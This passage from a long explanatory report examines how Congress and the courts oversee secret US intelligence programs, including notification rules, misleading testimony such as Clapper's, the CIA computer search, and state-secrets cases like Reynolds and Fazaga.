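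After March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court handled 606 such targets in 2025 and would need far more staff to take on the nearly 350,000 under Section 702. Many of those targets would not meet the probable-cause standard. Senators Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, have asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, the order could again allow some surveillance on the president's authority alone, without a judge's approval.

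Supporters hoped to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, and Senator Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, also wanted a vote before the new Congress (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Himes wanted it because he thought the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". The 27 groups behind the letter in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) wanted to wait for the new Congress because they expected a better chance of a warrant requirement.

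## Informing Congress and checking what it is told

The FISA court hears only about surveillance that needs its approval, but Congress is supposed to hear about all intelligence work, including the espionage and covert action abroad that no judge reviews. Before 1976, a few senior members oversaw the agencies through occasional private briefings. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* quotes Church as saying of that arrangement, "The watchdog committee never really watched the dog." The intelligence committees replaced it, and Congress has since written most of the agencies' obligations to those committees into law.

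### The duty to inform

Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not started. The president must also promptly report any illegal activity and what the government is doing to correct it. The law allows an activity to begin without the committees' approval.

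Agencies must also give the committees any material the committees request for their work. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* shows that Congress added the legal basis for an activity to this requirement in 2010. The addition would have mattered for the secret legal opinions behind Stellar Wind.

Agencies must inform the committees only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". But under another clause, nothing in the law lets an agency withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The executive branch has tended to rely on the first clause and Congress on the second, and they have never agreed on how to reconcile the two.

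A congressional committee cannot request papers about a compartment it does not know exists. Since 2022, intelligence agencies have had to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders in Congress before creating a "controlled access program" or any compartment within one. These programs are the intelligence agencies' counterpart to special access programs. An agency cannot spend money on a compartment created since December 23, 2024 until it has given that notice. Each agency must also send Congress an annual list of the compartments it has opened, kept or closed.

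### Findings and the Gang of Eight

Covert action has stricter rules. The president must sign a "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the finding to name the agencies taking part and say whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will play a significant role. The finding cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or any statute. In an emergency the president can decide first and produce the written finding within 48 hours, but cannot approve an operation that has already happened. Congress passed these rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the CIA's part in an arms shipment.

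The president normally reports a finding to both full intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The president may also give no advance notice, as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Reagan stretched this provision in 1986 when he told the CIA not to notify Congress of his arms sales to Iran. The committees learned of the sales from the press ten months later.

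Since 2010, a president who reports a finding only to the Gang of Eight must give them written reasons, and every 180 days must either inform the full committees or justify the restriction again. The president must also tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms, so they can object to being excluded.

Agencies have often briefed only the "Gang of Four", the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, on sensitive programs that are not covert action, usually ways of collecting intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) found no basis for this practice in statute or in the committees' rules. The briefings are oral, and nobody takes notes. Some critics consider them unlawful. Defenders answer that restricted briefings protect ongoing operations,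 and that the members who attend can take their concerns to the president or try to cut off the money. No statute forbids those members to tell the rest of their committee what they heard, so their silence is partly a matter of custom.

Some military operations fall outside this system. The law exempts "traditional military activities" from the rules on covert action, even when the armed forces hide their role. The Pentagon reports these operations to the defense committees, often after they have taken place. Members of Congress have worried that the Pentagon labels too much of its secret work as preparation for a possible battlefield, which keeps that work away from the intelligence committees.

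### The secret budget

Congress also controls intelligence agencies' funding. An agency can generally spend only on activities Congress has specifically authorized, and never on one for which Congress has denied funds. The public sees little more than the totals, which for fiscal year 2024 were $76.5 billion for national intelligence and $29.8 billion for military intelligence. The details are in classified documents that few members of Congress may read.

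Two sets of committees share this power. The intelligence committees authorize programs, and the appropriations committees, through their defense subcommittees, fund them. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that agencies exploit this division. An agency that the intelligence committee has turned down can quietly ask the appropriators instead, who have far less time for the subject. Kit Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that the Senate's defense appropriators usually spent "about twenty minutes" on the whole intelligence bill.

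In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called a classified program wasteful and dangerous on the Senate floor. It was reportedly a satellite that could take pictures only by day and in clear weather, and whose cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. His committee had twice voted to end the program, with bipartisan support, but the appropriators had funded it anyway. The commission on the September 11 attacks wanted to give the intelligence committees the power both to authorize programs and to appropriate money for them, but the Senate rejected the idea by 73 votes to 24. All but one of the senators on the Appropriations Committee voted against it.

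### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller had faced a harder version of this problem the year before. On July 17, 2003, the heads of the CIA and the NSA briefed him and the three other leaders of the intelligence committees on the warrantless surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. Media Matters (2006), a liberal group that monitors the press, reproduced much of the letter. Rockefeller wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff or a lawyer, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms as a record.

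The program continued. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to his book *State of War*, which the digital-rights group EFF quotes in its timeline of the surveillance. Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, days after The New York Times revealed the program.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, sharply criticized Rockefeller, saying that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts remembered many briefings at which Rockefeller had raised no objection, and times when Rockefeller had told Cheney he supported the program. Rockefeller replied that the administration had never met its duty to inform Congress fully. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the program on the day he wrote the letter,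 which is compatible with Roberts's memory if the other briefings came later. Cheney called the objection a "CYA", slang for a letter written to protect its author from blame, according to the headline of The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have pressed him and the other briefed members, demanded the legal opinions, or asked for a briefing of the full committee. But Rockefeller was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena alone. To cut the program's funding, he would have needed the votes of senators who were not allowed to know what they were voting on. The briefings may also have left out a good deal. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said his briefings contained "omissions of consequence" and that "you don't even know what questions to ask". Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee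 when the program began, said nobody had told him it would involve eavesdropping on Americans.

The administration's decision to inform only congressional leaders was also legally doubtful, because the provision allowing this covers covert action, and the NSA's program was surveillance.

### Why members who object stay quiet

Members of Congress can reveal a secret in its proceedings without going to prison, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone outside Congress from holding them to account for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud to a subcommittee from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed them in the public record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the hearing, but not for their arrangements with a private publisher.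 A member who hands papers to a journalist therefore takes a much greater risk than one who reads them out in the chamber.

Congress can still punish its own members. The Speech or Debate Clause protects their speech from challenge outside the House but not within it, as a book of precedents from the U.S. House of Representatives notes. Under Senate rules, a member who discloses classified information can face censure or lose a committee seat, according to The Intercept (2014). Former senator Mike Gravel told the outlet that the biggest fear was what colleagues would think. Members may also fear doing real damage, because after only a short briefing they cannot easily tell which detail would expose a source.

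The Senate does have an official way to publish a secret over the president's objection. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on a blog about congressional law, sets out the steps in section 8 of the resolution that created the intelligence committee:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
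2. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the question to the full Senate.
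5. The Senate debates in closed session and then votes in public, without revealing the information. It must finish by the ninth day after the referral.

After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had never used the procedure in nearly forty years. Critics took this as a sign that Congress would not openly question the agencies' claims about secrecy. Several senators had been saying they had wanted to warn the public about the phone-records program but could not. A senator who objected could not have started the process alone, however, because the first step needs a majority of the committee.

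The legal basis for the Senate committee's power to declassify information is also disputed. The CIA and the White House resisted this power so strongly in 1976 that the Senate created the committee by resolution instead of by law, according to The Cipher Brief. A resolution did not need the president's signature, and it postponed a constitutional fight over who may declassify.

The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes a similar rule in the House. The House committee used it in January 2018, when the Republican majority voted to release a memo that accused the FBI of misleading the FISA court about Carter Page. President Trump did not object. He did object when the committee then voted to release the Democrats' reply, which came out two weeks later with deletions. The rule worked quickly for a disclosure that the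 president wanted, but that is weak evidence of how it would work against a president determined to keep a secret.

### Why Congress seldom finds out for itself

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for a legislature to supervise an agency. In "police patrols", the legislature looks for trouble itself by reading documents, holding hearings and inspecting the agency. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to complain, and acts when they do. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on their article list the right to challenge an agency in court as one of the alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz thought it was sensible to prefer alarms, because patrols waste time on agencies that are behaving well.

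Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, explain that this reasoning fails for intelligence because few outsiders can raise an alarm. Patients, relatives and reporters can see when a military hospital neglects wounded soldiers, but most people under secret surveillance know of nothing to report. Congress then depends on leaks, which the agencies punish, or on officials to volunteer the facts. Mike DeWine, a Republican who served on the Senate committee, said of those officials, "they answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions".

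Routine inspections by Congress would suit secret programs better than waiting for complaints, but members gain little from them. Zegart points out that voters rarely care about intelligence and that few interest groups lobby on it. Members cannot tell constituents what they have done, and the work brings no money to their districts. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA and the CIA, said nobody ever got "a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee.

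Members also arrive knowing little about intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. Graham estimated that a senator needed half of the eight years allowed on the intelligence committee to learn the basics. The Senate abolished the eight-year limit in 2005, but the House still had a term limit for its committee when Zegart wrote, around 2011.

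More staff with the right clearances could make up for some of this. The Senate committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 percent. Few aides in members' own offices had clearances, and hardly any had one high enough for the committee's work. Members had to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staff member guessed that fewer than half of the members ever went. The Government Accountability Office, which audits most of the government for Congress, had about a thousand employees with top secret clearances, but only 73 could see the most sensitive intelligence. The intelligence agencies had kept the office out of the CIA for more than forty years.

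Zegart also found that the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, compared with 104 for the Foreign Affairs Committee. These counts are weak evidence on their own, since one well-prepared closed hearing may achieve more than ten public ones, and the prospect of a hearing can deter an agency. The figures on staff and experience are stronger evidence, though they are now more than fifteen years old. Zegart concludes that ending executive secrecy would not be enough, because members who don't understand a program cannot ask good questions about it, however much they are told.

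### The interrogation study and the search of Senate computers

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the September 11 attacks. Its staff worked for years in a CIA-leased building in Virginia, reviewing more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records. The committee approved a report of about 6,700 pages in December 2012 and published a summary of roughly 500 pages two years later.

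The staff could compare what CIA officials had told Congress with what their colleagues had written at the time. The agency had said that it held fewer than 100 detainees, but the staff counted at least 119 in its records. The staff also disputed the agency's claims that the harsh methods had produced vital intelligence. Critics objected that the staff never interviewed the CIA officers involved and that the Republican staff had withdrawn early. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, so the staff used transcripts of interviews the CIA's inspector general had conducted earlier. The lack of new interviews weakens the study's judgments about what officers intended more than its count of detainees.

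The CIA's control of the building and the computers caused a confrontation. The staff had found an internal CIA review, prepared for the former director Leon Panetta, that supported some of the conclusions the agency disputed in its official response to their study. They took a copy back to the Senate. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review, and a CIA lawyer reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

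Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, described the search on the Senate floor that March and said it might have violated the separation of powers. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized, and the Justice Department prosecuted neither side.

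A review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, saying the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could search what. The rules seem to have been vague, and the CIA had good reason to find out whether a sensitive document had leaked. But the agency was searching the files of people investigating it, and the committee had accepted an arrangement that made this technically easy.

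The committee sent its summary to the executive branch for declassification and spent months arguing over deletions. Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) argued that using section 8 would have produced a better deal, because it forces the president to take personal responsibility for an objection. Gravel urged Senator Mark Udall, who had just lost reelection, to read the report into the record. Udall did not need to, because the committee released the summary that December. The day after the release, he described parts of the still-classified Panetta review on the Senate floor, and nobody punished him.

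### Officials who misled Congress

Congress relies on testimony much more often than it reviews millions of documents. The table compares three officials who gave Congress false or misleading answers about secret programs.

| | Richard Helms, 1973 | Elliott Abrams, 1986 | James Clapper, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Former CIA director, nominated as ambassador to Iran | Assistant secretary of state | Director of National Intelligence |
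| Question | Had the CIA tried to overthrow Chile's government or passed money to opponents of Salvador Allende? | Was any foreign government helping to supply the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government? | Did the NSA collect "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans? |
| Answer | "No, sir" to both | No | "No, sir", then "not wittingly" |
| Truth | The CIA had encouraged a coup in 1970 to keep Allende from the presidency, and had funded Allende's opponents | Two months earlier, Abrams had asked Brunei for $10 million for the Contras | The NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk |
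| Who else knew | Probably the questioner, Stuart Symington, who sat on a panel that oversaw the CIA | Apparently none of the legislators | The questioner, Ron Wyden, and others on the committee, but not the public |
| Consequence | No-contest plea in 1977 to two misdemeanors, a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence | Guilty plea in 1991 to two misdemeanors, probation, and a pardon in 1992 | An apology |

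Helms believed his duty to protect secrets outweighed his duty to answer Congress. The judge told him he stood before the court in disgrace, but retired CIA colleagues raised the money for his fine.

Iran-Contra involved many more officials. Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras' war, so the staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy office, organized a private supply network. They funded it partly with profits from the arms sales to Iran. In August 1986 Oliver North, who ran the network, met members of the House intelligence committee and denied raising money for the Contras or giving them military advice. His superior, John Poindexter, sent him a message that read "Well done".

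Juries later convicted both men of other offenses, including obstructing Congress in North's case and lying to it in Poindexter's. Appeals courts overturned the verdicts because both men had testified publicly to Congress under immunity in 1987, and their testimony might have influenced witnesses at their trials. A jury also convicted Clair George, a former head of the CIA's clandestine service, of lying to Congress. President George H. W. Bush pardoned George, Abrams and four others on Christmas Eve 1992.

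Clapper's case is unusual because much of his immediate audience knew his answer was wrong. He misled the public and those members of Congress who had not followed the classified briefings. Wyden could not correct him without revealing the program.

### Clapper's explanations

Clapper gave different explanations after Snowden exposed the program in June 2013. He first told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" way he could, because he could not safely answer the question in public. He added that he understood "collect" to mean taking a book off the shelf and reading it, so unread phone records in a database would not count. A Defense Department manual then in force defined collection in roughly that way. Later that month he apologized in a letter to Feinstein, calling his answer "clearly erroneous." He said he had been thinking of the contents of communications and had forgotten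 about the phone records.

Clapper's critics replied that he could not have both forgotten the program and chosen his words to conceal it. Wyden had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before, and afterwards gave him a chance to amend his answer. Clapper could also have said he would answer only in closed session, as intelligence officials often do.

Robert Litt, Clapper's general counsel, maintained that Clapper had not seen the question in advance and had forgotten the program. Clapper's staff had admitted the mistake privately to Wyden's office soon after the hearing. Clapper's defenders also thought it unfair to ask about a classified program in public, since even a refusal to answer might have revealed it.

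Either explanation might be true, but they are hard to reconcile. Clapper's answer at the March 12 hearing is less damaging to him than what his office did afterward. Whatever he was thinking when he answered, his office soon knew that he had told the public something false, and it left the statement uncorrected for almost three months, until a leak forced a correction.

### Why prosecutions are rare

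Two federal laws cover most lies to Congress. A witness under oath commits perjury by willfully saying something important that he or she does not believe. The false-statements law does not require an oath, but the speaker must know that the statement is false. For Congress, it covers mainly administrative matters and authorized investigations or reviews. Each crime normally carries up to five years in prison. Helms and Abrams pleaded instead to misdemeanors that amounted to withholding information.

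A witness can mislead Congress without breaking the perjury law. In *Bronston v. United States*, decided in January 1973, a lawyer had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account for years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction because a literally true answer is not perjury, even when the witness means it to mislead. The Court held that the questioner is responsible for noticing the evasion and asking again.

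The rule might not have protected Clapper, because his "No, sir" was false in ordinary English. He could have argued that "collect" had a technical meaning, or that he had made an honest mistake, and a prosecutor would have had to disprove both beyond a reasonable doubt. Helms could have argued that the CIA never tried to overthrow Allende's government in 1970 because Allende had not yet taken office, but that would not have helped with his answer about money.

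Secrecy makes a trial even harder. A defendant can insist on using classified documents, so the government must choose between disclosing them and dropping the case. The Carter administration accepted Helms's plea partly to avoid that choice. A 1980 law lets judges decide before a trial which classified documents can be used and replace some with summaries, but it does not force the government to release anything. In 1989 a judge dismissed the charges against Joseph Fernandez, a CIA station chief accused of lying to Iran-Contra investigators, after the attorney general refused to allow disclosure of secrets the defense needed.

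The Justice Department also has a conflict of interest. Like the witness, it belongs to the executive branch, and may have approved the program the witness was protecting. Congress can refer a case to it but cannot make it act. An independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed by judges under a law that expired in 1999, brought the Iran-Contra charges. In December 2013 seven House Republicans, including Jim Sensenbrenner, asked the department to investigate Clapper. The five-year deadline for charging him passed in March 2018 without a prosecution.

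The Justice Department, which answers to the president, can also be too eager to prosecute. In September 2025 it obtained an indictment of James Comey, the former FBI director, for allegedly lying to the Senate in 2020, days after Trump publicly called for action against him. A judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Congress cannot rely on prosecutors to deter witnesses from lying if the decision to charge depends on whether the president likes the witness.

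### Making an answer checkable

A committee can do more to prevent a false answer than to punish one. It is best to start before the hearing by requesting the documents that would show whether an answer is true. The law already entitles the intelligence committees to these documents. The staff of the interrogation study caught the error about the number of detainees because they had the records, which skilled questioning could not have replaced.

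It also helps to define the terms in a question to an intelligence agency. Wyden's "any type of data at all" was broad, but defining "collect" to include storing records nobody had read would have ruled out Clapper's first explanation.

The committee can then send the important questions again in writing and ask a named official to sign the answers after checking the files. This gives a witness who forgot a program a chance to remember it, and makes it harder for one who repeats a false answer to blame surprise. Members who missed the briefing can also read the written reply. Rockefeller and Roberts disagreed about who had said what at their meetings, and neither could produce a shared record. For covert action, presidents must now record which members they told and when, but they do not have to record what the members heard.

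Corrections need a deadline. A committee could require witnesses to correct any error within, say, ten days of discovering it, and announce publicly that an answer has changed even if the correct one has to stay secret. Such a notice after Clapper's testimony would have told citizens not to rely on it, without describing the phone-records program. The agencies would object that even a notice gives an adversary a hint, and sometimes they would be right. They can avoid the problem by declining to answer in public.

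None of this works if an agency can miss the deadline without consequences. A subpoena usually needs the support of the majority, whose members may not want to embarrass a president of their own party. A restriction on spending is easier to make automatic. Congress has already barred spending on new compartments until the agency reports them, and it could also bar spending until the agency provides overdue answers.

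## Suing over a secret program

One person can sue over a secret program, while a legislator who objects to it needs colleagues' votes to act. A judge hearing the suit can order the government to produce documents or stop breaking the law. But most suits over secret surveillance and detention have ended before any judge decided whether the program was legal, either because the plaintiffs could not prove that they were victims or because the government persuaded the court that the evidence was too secret to use.

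### Proving an injury

Federal courts can decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must first establish standing. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the injury must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. It must also be fairly traceable to the conduct the plaintiff is challenging, and a court ruling must be able to remedy it. Someone who suspects a wiretap usually can't meet this test, because the agency won't say whether there is one.

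The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued on the day Section 702 became law in 2008. Their work involved phone calls and emails with people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, including some it associated with terrorism. An appeals court let them sue because their fear of interception was reasonable. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 5 votes to 4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs were relying on five guesses:

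1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 and not some other surveillance power.
3. The FISA court would approve its procedures.
4. It would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs' own messages would be among them.

The third assumption, that the FISA court would approve the surveillance, was hardly a guess, since the court seldom refuses the government. The second, that the government would use Section 702, was a more serious obstacle. Even plaintiffs who could prove that the NSA had read their email might not know which law it had used, and so could not trace the injury to Section 702.

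The plaintiffs also said that the surveillance was already burdening them in ways such as having to avoid some phone calls and travel to meet people in person. Alito answered that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money out of fear. He relied on *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case in which the court rejected a suit by people who said the Army's files on civilians had discouraged their political activity. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception was at least as likely as most future events that people plan for.

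At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' messages. Alito objected that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case. That is a good reason not to rule on whether the government is watching a particular person. But the court could have allowed people who regularly talk to likely targets to sue based on a substantial risk of interception, without revealing whether any one of them was under surveillance.

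### The promise of notice

Alito wrote that Section 702 could still be challenged after the ruling. If the government prosecuted someone with evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance, he wrote, it would have to notify that person, who could then contest the surveillance. Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the court of this. But no defendant had ever received such a notice, according to The Intercept's *DOJ Still Ducking Scrutiny* (2014). Prosecutors had disclosed ordinary FISA orders without mentioning that Section 702 material had helped to obtain them.

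After the ruling, Verrilli asked the department's national security lawyers why they had not raised the problem when they checked his briefs. They called it a misunderstanding, according to Charlie Savage of The New York Times, quoted in emptywheel's *12 Years Later, DOJ Is Still Struggling Through Dragnet Discovery Issues* (2013). The government began sending notices late in 2013.

The Department of Justice (2013) told senators that its brief had been "an accurate statement of the law" and that it had now notified two defendants. A post on Just Security replied that the department had not been following the law it described, and that the court had relied on it to do so. The reply is persuasive, though the false assurance may not have changed the result, since Alito also wrote that even if no one else could sue, that would not be a reason to let these plaintiffs sue.

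The Justice Department also had not told the justices that the NSA was collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's address. It said the collection was classified and irrelevant to standing. Senators Wyden and Udall (2014) replied that misleading statements to the court remained uncorrected.

### The crash at Waycross

A plaintiff who has standing still has to prove the case, and the government can withhold evidence by claiming the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set the modern rules for the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

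On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the survivors' statements. The secretary of the Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force offered instead to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could decide whether it was privileged. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages.

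The Supreme Court reversed his decision 6 to 3. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that only the government can claim the privilege, and that the head of the responsible department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no amount of need can overcome a valid claim.

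Vinson warned against leaving control of evidence "to the caprice of executive officers". But he wrote that once the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The justices never read the accident report. They thought that it probably mentioned the secret equipment, and that the widows had weakened their claim to need the report by declining to question the crew. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the court could have ruled for the widows or had a judge read the report privately, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*. The widows later settled for $170,000.

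In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead observers found the declassified report through a website. It contained evidence of negligence. The Air Force had not fitted the plane with heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires. FindLaw notes that the report contained nothing secret about the equipment.

The families returned to court, alleging that officials had lied in their sworn statements. The government denied this (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). In 2005 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against the families. It held that officials could honestly have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked, not just its secret equipment. That is possible, because one sworn statement mentioned "flying safety" as well as secret equipment. But Vinson's opinion rested on the danger of exposing the equipment. Even if nobody lied, the justices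 were mistaken about what they were protecting, and a judge could have discovered this by reading the report.

### Losing a document or losing the case

In *Reynolds* the government won the right to withhold a document, but the widows could have gone to trial without it. An older rule, from *Totten v. United States* in the 1870s, ends a suit entirely. The estate of a Civil War spy sued for his pay, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the contract itself was secret. A spy makes such a contract knowing that he may be unable to enforce it in court, but people whom the government has detained or spied on never agreed to that risk.

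Appeals courts have nevertheless dismissed their cases too. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI* (2024) lists three situations in which losing the evidence can mean losing the case:

- The plaintiff cannot prove the basic claim without it.
- The defendant needs it for a valid defense.
- Secret and public evidence are so entangled that any trial would risk disclosing secrets.

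Macedonian police seized Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which had mistaken him for a terrorism suspect. The agency held him in Afghanistan for about four months and then left him on a road in Albania. He sued the CIA's former director, George Tenet, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2007, even though journalists and European investigators had published much of the story. The judges said a trial would require evidence about how the CIA ran its detention program and who took part. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that El-Masri's account was true and ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000.

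Binyam Mohamed and four other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights that took them to secret prisons. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by 6 votes to 5. The majority assumed that the men might be able to prove their case with public evidence, but thought that Jeppesen could not defend itself without risking the disclosure of secrets. It suggested that Congress or the executive branch could compensate the men instead.

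Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, asked an American court only to order two former CIA contractors to provide documents and testimony for Polish prosecutors, who were investigating his treatment at a CIA prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed, but in 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm its location. The court reasoned that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation and could make foreign intelligence services less willing to trust the CIA. The dissenters, Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor, thought the court was protecting the government from embarrassment over something everyone knew.

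An ally may care about the difference between a news report and an official admission. But if that difference justifies secrecy, publicity alone will rarely help a plaintiff, however many facts are already known.

### When the injury itself is secret

In surveillance cases, the evidence a plaintiff needs to establish standing is often covered by the state secrets privilege. In 2004, Treasury officials accidentally gave lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, a classified document that apparently showed the NSA had intercepted their calls. The lawyers sued, but in 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not use the document or even their memories of it.

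A trial judge later ruled for them, relying on public evidence and the right to sue that Congress created in FISA. The appeals court overturned that judgment in 2012, holding that Congress had not made the government itself liable under that provision. Victims of the warrantless wiretapping also could not sue the phone companies that had helped, because Congress gave them immunity in 2008.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over the collection of messages from internet cables. Its site exchanged more than a trillion communications a year with people around the world, and it argued that it had standing because the NSA must have copied some of them. An appeals court let the suit go ahead in 2017. When Wikimedia asked the government how the system worked, the government claimed the state secrets privilege.

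In 2021 the same appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of interception to go to trial. It dismissed the case anyway, because the government could not answer that evidence without revealing how it monitored the cables. Plaintiffs who have enough evidence of surveillance to satisfy *Clapper* can therefore still lose if the government's defense is secret.

### The informant who changed his story

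In *Fazaga*, three Muslim men in Southern California sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had sent an informant, Craig Monteilh, into mosques and gyms in 2006 and 2007 to record people because of their religion. The FBI said the investigation, called Operation Flex, had focused on fewer than 25 people. The plaintiffs had an advantage that is rare in such cases, because the FBI had confirmed during a 2009 prosecution that Monteilh was its informant. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the state secrets privilege over whom the FBI had investigated, why, and how.

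The trial judge dismissed most of the suit in 2012, but acknowledged that the state secrets privilege "may unfortunately mean the sacrifice of individual liberties", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*. The Ninth Circuit revived several claims and held that FISA's procedure for judges to review surveillance records in private replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in 2022.

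The Ninth Circuit revived the religious discrimination claims again in December 2024. It held that the government could end the suit only by showing that it would actually win on the basis of the secret information, and that the trial judge could examine that information in private to decide this. But the court dismissed the claims for damages against individual agents, as the Supreme Court had done in James Stanley's LSD case.

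In 2025 Monteilh began emailing the lawyers to take back his sworn statements. According to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, he called them 50 to 60 percent lies or "half truths", said he had wanted revenge on the FBI, and accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of knowing that the statements were false. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling and told the trial court to reconsider the case in light of recent developments, as Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers at CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group, say they will continue the case.

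Monteilh has sworn to two contradictory accounts, so neither is strong evidence on its own. The FBI's files could show which is closer to the truth, but the government says the relevant parts are secret. Fifteen years after the men sued, no court has decided whether the bureau chose its targets by religion.

### The case for the privilege

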